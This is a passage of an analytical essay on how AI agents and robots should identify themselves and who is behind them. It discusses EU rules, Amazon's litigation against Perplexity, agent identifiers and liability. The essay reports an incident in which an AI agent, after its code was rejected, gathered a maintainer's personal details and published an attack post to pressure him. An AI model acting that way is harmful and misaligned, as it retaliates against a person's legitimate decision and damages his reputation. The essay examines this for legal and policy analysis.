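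The Commission's best argument is the notice's purpose, which according to the Act's recitals is to let people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust the system. A restaurateur cannot sensibly accept a €3,000 booking without knowing who will pay. But courts use a law's purpose to interpret its words, and Article 50(1) does not mention a principal. EU courts also require a clear legal basis for penalties. A provider whose agents always identify themselves as AI, but never name the user, would probably have a good defence against a fine.

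Other EU laws more clearly require an agent to name who is behind it when it is selling something. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader that phones a consumer to make a sale must begin by saying who it is and who, if anyone, it is calling for. The E-Commerce Directive requires commercial messages to make clear who they are sent for. The sales agent that emails the baker therefore has to name the software company, whatever Article 50(1) means. Neither directive covers a call from a diner's agent to a restaurateur, because the diner is not selling anything.

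It is also unclear whose name an agent should give when it acts for several parties. An AI that writes to candidates on behalf of a recruitment agency could name the agency or its client. Recruiters often withhold the client's name so that candidates don't apply directly, but the guidelines, as worded, might require the agent to reveal it in the first message.

### A name and number on the robot

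American states have been clearer about physical machines. In 2017 Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots, which requires each robot to carry a plate or marker with the owner's name and contact details and a unique identification number. Florida passed a law the same year that requires a similar marker and makes owners carry at least $100,000 of general liability insurance for damage from all their robots combined.

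The number is useful because a company may run 1,000 identical robots. If the woman with the broken hip knows only whose robot hit her, the company can reply that it has no record of a collision. If she has the number, she can ask for that robot's recordings from the time she was hit, and the company will find it harder to deny that the robot was there.

Florida requires insurance, so there should be some money to pay a claim against whoever is named. But her losses alone came to $100,000, which could use up the minimum cover.

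The marker on a delivery robot, like the owner's name on a traction engine, helps only if somebody reads it, and an injured person may be unable to. But the robot moves at walking pace, so a passer-by can photograph it. The marker is of little use to a blind person who is alone when a robot hits them, but it might help if the robot also said its number aloud when asked.

The plate names the robot's owner, which may not be the restaurant whose food it is carrying. The owner's name is usually more useful to an injured pedestrian, because the owner is more likely to control the sensors and keep the recordings.

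### An attack by an agent of unknown ownership

Software agents do not have to carry anything like a license plate to identify who is behind them. In February 2026, one attacked Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts.

According to Willison (2026), the incident began when an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The task was labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

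Shambaugh wrote that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and used it in the post. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he described the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

An AI label would have added little. The code was clearly machine-written, and the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji that Willison recognised as a sign of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Shambaugh had rejected the code because it came from an AI. But he didn't have the name of a person who could take the post down, or whom he could sue if they refused.

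Nor did it help Shambaugh that he could decline to deal with the agent, since it attacked him for declining.

The operator later came forward but remained anonymous. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* summarises the operator's account that the agent ran on a schedule with minimal supervision and used language models from several companies. Probably no single one of those companies could see everything the agent did.

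This account is hard to test without knowing who gave it, and the details affect how much the operator is to blame. Someone who told an agent to smear a critic has behaved worse than someone who started it and stopped monitoring it. In either case, Shambaugh was harmed while the operator stayed anonymous.

American law gives people in his position a slow way to get a name. They can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website to reveal what it knows about the account, which may be only an email address. Because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound. A New Jersey court set out an influential version of this test in *Dendrite v. Doe* in 2001.

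### The shopper that looked like Chrome

Amazon had the opposite problem with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. The assistant logs in to a customer's own Amazon account, so Amazon knew which customer it was shopping for. But Amazon could not easily tell whether the customer or a program was doing the shopping, because Comet presented itself as Google Chrome.

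*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter for Amazon, demanded that Perplexity stop disguising its assistant, Comet, and respect Amazon's decisions about AI agents. According to the letter, Amazon asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify Comet, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

Kaba gave security as one reason, citing reports that attackers could trick Comet into handing over its users' data. He also argued that the assistant might miss better prices or delivery options. Perplexity saw a commercial motive and accused Amazon of trying to stop people from escaping its "pervasive advertising" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Both explanations may be right, since a program can be a security risk and also ignore advertisements.

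If Perplexity had identified its assistant, it would have lost access to Amazon's shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the company declined to use a "user-agent string" that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. A user-agent string is a line of text that tells a website what program a browser is. Restaurants that hang up on bots give the bots' makers a similar reason not to disclose them.

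Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The case has since gone through several stages:

- On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a temporary order against Perplexity. Courthouse News quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but not Amazon's. The order never took effect because courts suspended it, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain.
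- On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside. It held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", and that the users were accessing Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning that it was not deciding whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence.
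- On 10 September, the appeals court left that ruling in place despite a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
- On 21 September, Amazon filed a revised complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that it also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

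Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent the evening before it filed the revised complaint, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent cannot see people's passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

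The Ninth Circuit's reasoning resembles the rule in agency law that a program is an instrument and its user is the one who acts. This reasoning favours the company that makes the program, but in comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what it means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now sue instead. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Shoppers who tried to use Muse saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

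Suppose a woman asks Comet to reorder cat litter. Perplexity decided that the browser should pass itself off as Chrome, and she may not know that it does. If Amazon closed her account over the disguise, she would suffer for Perplexity's decision.

A company can shift blame for its own design by naming the customer behind an agent. If an agent books a table and nobody shows up, the restaurant needs the customer's name. But if a browser is disguised or an agent is faulty, the third party also needs to know who built the software.

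### Names that a stranger can check

Any caller can claim to be calling on behalf of Ms Okafor, and any program can send a user-agent string that contains "Chrome". Engineers have developed stronger ways to show who is behind an agent.

One is to sign the agent's requests to websites cryptographically, as ChatGPT Agent did in Staufer and colleagues' Index. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its own website.
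2. Whenever the agent asks a website for a page, it uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the site's address and the time. It sends the signature along with the request.
3. The website looks up the published key and checks that the signature matches. Without the private key, an impostor cannot produce a matching signature, and an old one soon expires.
4. The website decides whether to admit the agent, limit what it does or turn it away.

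This would have met Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself, but it shows only which company's agent is visiting. Shambaugh would not have learned from it who was running crabby-rathbun.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 does. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it, including its safety certifications and whom to contact to shut it down. The identifier would also give investigators a starting point after an accident. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where agents make financial transactions or contact real people.

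A restaurant, for example, might receive a reference such as K4471 with every booking from an AI. If the agent made the same booking thirty times, the manager could look up K4471 and ask the agent's operator to stop it. A signature alone would show only that the bookings came from one of the many thousands of agents a company is running.

The identifier works only if somebody attaches it. A company that hosts agents for its customers can do so automatically, but a person who runs one on their own computer can leave it off. Sites such as GitHub could refuse submissions from AI agents without an identifier, although this wouldn't stop an agent that passed as human.

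The European Commission mentions a third method in a footnote to its guidelines. The EU's Digital Identity Wallets, and the Business Wallets it has proposed, can store electronic statements that verify an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Ms Okafor's company might obtain a signed statement that a particular agent acts for it and may spend up to €3,000. The agent would present this when booking, and the restaurant's software would check the issuer's signature and whether the company had withdrawn its permission.

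A statement like this works much like a written power of attorney. It could show both whom the agent acts for and how much it may spend, which a signed web request doesn't. But a waiter can't check a digital signature over the telephone, so the agent would have to send the statement to the restaurant's booking system. The Commission offers the wallets only as an example and asks agents to prove their identity "to the extent feasible".

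### Keeping the name sealed

Reliable names make the privacy problem worse. A man may want an agent to ring clinics about an HIV test, and a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband may want one to ask landlords about flats. If their agents have to name them on every call, dozens of strangers will learn something that could hurt them. A landlord might turn someone down because of a foreign surname before hearing anything else. Paragraph 31 makes no exception for these people. A human assistant could say that he was calling for a client without giving the client's name.

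The law can let a human assistant act without naming the person he works for because the assistant is himself liable on any contract he makes. An AI agent has no such liability, which is a good reason to ask more of its user. But the user doesn't have to give their name to everyone the agent contacts.

One compromise would work like vehicle number plates. Anyone can read a plate, but only some people, for limited reasons, can find out who the car is registered to. An AI agent could say that it is an AI and give a reference number, while the company that issued the number kept the user's name on file. If someone showed evidence that they had suffered harm, the company or a court would release the name. Shambaugh could have used the blog post as his evidence.

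Whether this helped in ordinary cases would depend on the cost. If getting a name costs $400 in fees and legal help, a restaurant that has lost $3,000 on a private room will probably pay it, but one that has lost $150 on an empty table will not. For small losses, the issuer could forward complaints to the user without revealing who she is, or pay valid claims and recover the money from her.

If the issuer had to pay, it would be in the same position as Daniel when he books for a client he won't name. It would also have a reason to check its users' identities, since it would bear the loss if a name was false. Using an agent would cost a little more, and people without identity documents might be unable to get an agent.

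Whoever holds the names also has a record of what people ask their agents to do, which would interest hackers, blackmailers and some governments. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses the risks that identifiers and activity logs pose to privacy, and how they might concentrate power. Spreading the names among many issuers would limit the damage from any one leak, but the reference number would then have to show which issuer to ask.

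Most of these concerns don't apply to a company that runs delivery robots or sends sales emails. It already trades under a name, and the public has good reason to know it, so it has a much weaker case for a sealed identifier than the woman looking for a flat. A private caller could not always stay anonymous either. A restaurant could insist on a name before holding a room for forty people, or accept a deposit instead if the caller would rather not give their name.

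## The argument for a general duty to disclose

A restaurant can ask for a caller's name before it holds a room. A general duty to disclose would go much further. It would require anyone who deploys an AI agent to tell every person it affects that it is an AI, whether or not they ask. The argument for it has four premises:

1. People have a claim to know what they are dealing with.
2. Keeping quiet about it often deceives them.
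3. If they know, they can protect their own interests.
4. Telling them costs very little.

All four premises fit Dave Strauss's phone call well. But the duty is meant to cover everyone an agent affects, so the premises also have to hold for the woman with the pushchair and for people who never notice the agent.

### Do people have a claim to know?

Someone who answers a stranger's call decides how long to listen, how much to reveal and whether to be kind based partly on what she believes the caller is. A deployer that conceals that the caller is an AI agent takes some of that choice away from her, and she can object even if she loses nothing. For example, someone who spends an evening consoling a grieving stranger online can reasonably complain if she learns that the stranger was a program.

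However, people want to know many things that nobody has to tell them. A diner may be curious about his waiter's religion, but the restaurant has no duty to tell him, because the waiter has a right to privacy and his religion has no bearing on the meal. An AI booking agent has no private life to protect, though its user may. People therefore have a stronger claim to know that they are dealing with an AI, but that claim still depends on whether the fact matters to them. A truck driver has good reason to care whether a caller can discuss the price of a load. It is less clear why someone who has crossed safely in front of a car needs to know whether an AI was driving it.

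Most people say they want to know when a vehicle is driving itself. In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 members of the British public at the end of 2021, and 86% agreed that it has to be "clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself". When they surveyed 1,890 Americans a few months later, 79% agreed.

Experts were more divided. When Tennant and colleagues put the same statement to 80 people with an interest in the technology, 37 of whom worked on developing it, only 46% agreed. Almost a third disagreed, according to *Debate worth having*, an article from HERE, a company that makes maps for self-driving cars. The researchers found these experts through their own contacts and two Reddit forums, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

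The public surveys did not mention any cost of making self-driving cars recognisable, and few British respondents can have encountered one. Other disclosures were even more popular. Among the 992 British respondents who answered extra questions about collisions, 91% wanted companies to be able to explain what their vehicles did and 92% wanted investigators to get all the data. Either disclosure would help someone hit by a car more than a label would.

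Labels could suggest that other people should make allowances for the car. HERE lists the concern that a label could imply that other drivers, not the manufacturer, are responsible. At least 70% of the experts rejected the idea that pedestrians should have to adapt to self-driving cars. On this view, a car that needs a warning label is not ready for the road. But the survey had no question about why experts opposed labels, and some may have wanted to protect the car, since most expected people to take advantage of cautious vehicles. A legislature could address the concern about responsibility by requiring a label and forbidding companies to cite it against anyone their cars injure.

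HERE also reports an argument from consent. If a company tests its cars on public roads, everyone nearby is part of the experiment and should be able to agree to it. With a label on the car, they would know about the experiment but still couldn't opt out of it. Some scientists object that people behave differently around a marked car, which would distort the company's data.

A majority's wish does not create a duty by itself. If 86% of diners wanted to know their waiters' religion, restaurants would still have no duty to tell them. The British respondents also had mixed feelings about majority rule. Two thirds said self-driving vehicles should be introduced only with clear public support, but just 26% had confidence in the public to make the decisions. A large majority does give a legislature a good reason to pass a law, which would create a legal duty. Once people were used to the mark,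 an unmarked self-driving car would also mislead them, because they would assume it had a human driver.

### Lying, imitation and silence

An agent can deceive people by lying about what it is. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) mentions automated sales callers that deny being automated. A rule against lying would forbid this without requiring agents to volunteer the truth. Even that rule probably needs exceptions. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI that poses as a chatty grandmother to waste fraudsters' time, and it is hard to see how this wrongs them.

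Human-like design can deceive people without a false statement, as Google's Duplex did with its "ums" and pauses. Designers may have an honest reason for imitating human speech, such as making the conversation easier to follow. One way to test that reason is to check whether the imitation still works when listeners know about it. It did for YunYou's freight bot, so a company that wants the "um" only to make conversation smoother can keep it and still disclose the AI.

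Plain silence is harder to judge. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats in the belief that they were old. The judges thought that a seller who did nothing to cause a buyer's mistake generally need not correct it. A deployer that gives its agent a human voice causes people to mistake the agent for a human, or can at least easily foresee that they will, so there is good reason to be stricter with the deployer than with the oat seller. An agent that books a restaurant table through a web form causes no such mistake, because the staff see a name and a time and form no belief about who filled in the form.

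Whether an agent's silence deceives people also depends on what they assume. Nearly all the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI before any label identified it as one. If people come to assume that any unknown caller may be a machine, silence will deceive fewer of them, and the second premise will support a narrower duty.

### What people can do with the knowledge

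The third premise holds for Strauss, who could end his call, and for a borrower whose employer has cut her hours, who can insist on speaking to a human. It is much weaker for bystanders and for people who already know that an AI is trying to persuade them.

Lamo and Calo add a problem of scale. A thousand bots can make a politician look popular by following her account, or push a topic onto a website's list of trends. If each bot has a label, a reader who checks one follower learns that it is not a person, but the follower count and the list of trends are still wrong. The label is most useful to the website, which could leave labelled bots out of both, and the reader benefits only if it does.

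### How far "affect" reaches

A shop's pricing agent affects every customer without speaking to any of them. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), covers some of these agents. A business that uses a consumer's own data to set her price must disclose this with the price. Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge* gives the required wording as "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

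A shopper who sees this notice can log out and check the price again, or compare prices elsewhere, though she does not learn whether she is paying more than other people. The useful words in the notice are "your personal data". She would have the same reason to want to know if a clerk had read her purchase history and set her price by hand. An agent that lowers umbrella prices for everyone on dry days also affects her, but she could do nothing with a notice about it.

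An agent that only reads a website has a tiny effect on the site's owner. If Ms Okafor's agent looks up a restaurant's opening hours, it uses a little of the site's computing capacity and takes up nobody's attention. Lamo and Calo exclude such programs from their analysis, along with software that buys shares, because they are concerned with bots that start a communication. The effect grows with the number of agents, however, and if 50,000 read the page every hour, the owner may need a bigger server. The owner then has a good reason to want them to identify themselves, but a signed request that the server can check would be enough, without a label for a person to read.

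People can recognise a machine, such as a six-wheeled delivery robot, and still not know the fact about it that matters to them. Lamo and Calo describe ELLEgirlBuddy, an early chatbot that posed as a teenager to draw girls to a magazine's website. Few users took it for a real girl, but knowing it was a program would not have told them that the company also analysed their chats to learn about teenage girls as an audience for advertising.

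A duty to disclose to everyone an AI agent affects would therefore put AI labels in many places where people need a different fact, or none. A better rule would require deployers to tell people a fact if they don't already know it, could act on it, and can get it in time. For example, someone on a phone call usually needs to know that the caller is an AI, while a pedestrian near a robot is more likely to need to know that it is about to reverse.

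### The cost of one more label

Labelling an agent takes the deployer only a sentence or a sticker, but the label can do much larger harm. Labels reduced sales and cooperation in the experiments, and a disabled user whose agent gets cut off can miss bookings. Labels also take up readers' time. Someone who meets forty labelled agents a day and reads each label for three seconds spends two minutes a day on them, or about twelve hours a year.

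In practice she would soon stop reading. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, made a similar argument about mandatory disclosure in general, most fully in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and few people oppose it. But it works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, businesses present them well, and people notice, understand and use them. People also have to divide their attention among all the notices they see, even short ones, and lawmakers rarely count those before adding another. Since the 1980s, California has required warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, and most people walk past the ones that now hang in hotels and car parks.

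An AI label avoids part of this criticism. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were mainly concerned with long or complicated disclosures, such as those for mortgages and medical treatment. "This is an AI" takes a second to hear, and the listener can still hang up. Many of YunYou's truck drivers evidently understood this and hung up.

The criticism is more damaging to a general duty. If people saw the same label on chatbots, price tags and delivery robots, they would probably learn to ignore it everywhere, including on the calls where it could help them.

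### Making people speak

In the United States, a general duty would also raise a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. Courts give the government more power to compel speech in commerce. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can require a business to disclose plain facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

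Judge Jed Rakoff applied that test to New York's pricing law in October 2025, when he dismissed a challenge by a retailers' association. He found the notice factual and uncontroversial, and thought it irrelevant that shops would prefer not to display it. The retailers appealed, arguing in National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) that *Zauderer* was the wrong test.

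A booking call might qualify for the same lenient test, since the agent is proposing a commercial deal. But the leading cases concern businesses selling something, whereas a diner is buying.

Lamo and Calo are more concerned about how a general law would affect bots with no commercial purpose. It would force an artist to reveal whether a program writes the stories on the Twitter account @MagicRealismBot, when part of the pleasure is not being sure. It would also have spoiled an experiment by the political scientist Kevin Munger, who used bots posing as black and white men to rebuke people for racist abuse on Twitter. Rebukes from apparently white men with many followers reduced the abuse most, which Munger could not have found using labelled bots.

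Enforcing a general law could also expose the identities of people who are not using bots. Suppose an anonymous account keeps criticising a local politician, and he reports it as an unlabelled bot. The woman behind it may have no way to prove that she is human without revealing who she is, so the politician could learn her name through a law that requires only an AI label. Lamo and Calo also warn that labels would make it easy for a website or a foreign government to block all bots at once, including harmless ones such as an account that posts earthquake alerts.

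These are good objections to a law that covers every agent, but Lamo and Calo do not oppose all mandatory disclosure. They advise governments to try existing laws first and to aim any new ones at particular bots and harms. They also want a way for people to prove they are human without giving their names.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* suggests that California's narrow bot law may be a good template, though that law probably would not cover a call like the one to Strauss. *I Smell a Bot*, in the *Houston Law Review*, recommends widening the law's commercial part. A law limited to agents that contact people on business could cover booking calls without applying to the artist.

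### What human agents need not disclose

Daniel, Ms Okafor's human assistant, does not have to tell people that he is new to the job or reading from a script. If an AI agent is as reliable as Daniel, it may seem unfair to make only the agent disclose what it is, especially if listeners treat it worse as a result.

Human agents do have to disclose some things that listeners would otherwise get wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, requires social media influencers to reveal when a company is paying them to praise its products. Lamo and Calo think a similar rule for commercial bots is reasonable. Daniel does not need to say he is human because people already correctly assume it. He may also be personally liable if he books for a client he does not name, and he can call only so many restaurants in a day.

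But treating humans and AI alike would sometimes mean requiring humans to disclose more. A restaurant that wants a deposit needs to know if an agent cannot give a card number, and equally if Daniel cannot because Ms Okafor has not given him her card. The word "AI" is a rough way of conveying such limits, and it will become less accurate as agents improve. A duty to disclose the limit itself would stay useful for longer and apply to both callers.

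### Paying for the harm instead

Instead of requiring labels, a legislature could make deployers strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm their agents cause even if no one was careless. In *Powell v Fall*, the court held the owner of a traction engine strictly liable after the engine set fire to a haystack. Bramwell, one of the judges, reasoned that if a machine did not earn enough to pay for the damage it caused, the public would be better off without it.

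France has a rule close to this for road accidents. The 1985 Loi Badinter requires a driver's insurer to compensate an injured pedestrian, and the pedestrian's own carelessness generally defeats her claim only if it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Under such a rule, an insurer could hardly use an "AI" sticker to shift blame onto the pedestrian and reduce her damages.

Strict liability also helps people whom reasonable care would not have protected. With rear sensors, the fleet of delivery robots would still injure one person a year. The operator might owe her nothing under negligence law because it had been careful, but it would have to pay under strict liability. As the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980, strict liability also gives a company a reason to consider how much of a risky activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it. The operator might send out fewer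 robots at busy times.

Mrs Hale's pharmacy would have a reason to check its agent's answers if it had to pay for all the harm they caused. Having a pharmacist spend one minute checking each of the agent's 200 daily answers about doses, at $60 an hour, would cost $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. With about fifteen wrong answers a year, checking would save the pharmacy money if the average wrong answer did more than about $5,000 of damage. Callers would not need to know the error rate, or even that they were talking to an AI.

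The table compares the two approaches for people in different positions.

| Person | What an AI label does | What strict liability does |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurateur who answers a bot's call | Lets him hang up or ask for the diner | Very little, as he has lost only a few minutes |
| A pedestrian behind a reversing robot | Almost nothing | Pays for her injury and encourages the operator to fit a sensor |
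| Mrs Hale | Gives her some reason to check the dose | Pays for her injury and may lead the pharmacy to check it for her |
| A reader of a bot's political posts | Probably little | Nothing, as she cannot prove a loss |

Strict liability works better for physical injuries than for wasted time or manipulation. It still requires the robot to carry a name and number, though not necessarily an "AI" label, and the operator to have enough money or insurance to pay.

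Strict liability could also discourage companies from using safer machines if it applied only to AI. Suppose that moped couriers injure ten people a year in a town, four of them through carelessness, and that robots doing the same work would injure five. If the injuries are equally serious, the moped company, liable only for carelessness, pays for four and the robot company pays for five. The robot company therefore pays more in damages, although its robots hurt half as many people. A legislature could avoid this by applying strict liability to both companies. The moped company would then pay for all ten injuries, twice as many as the robot company.
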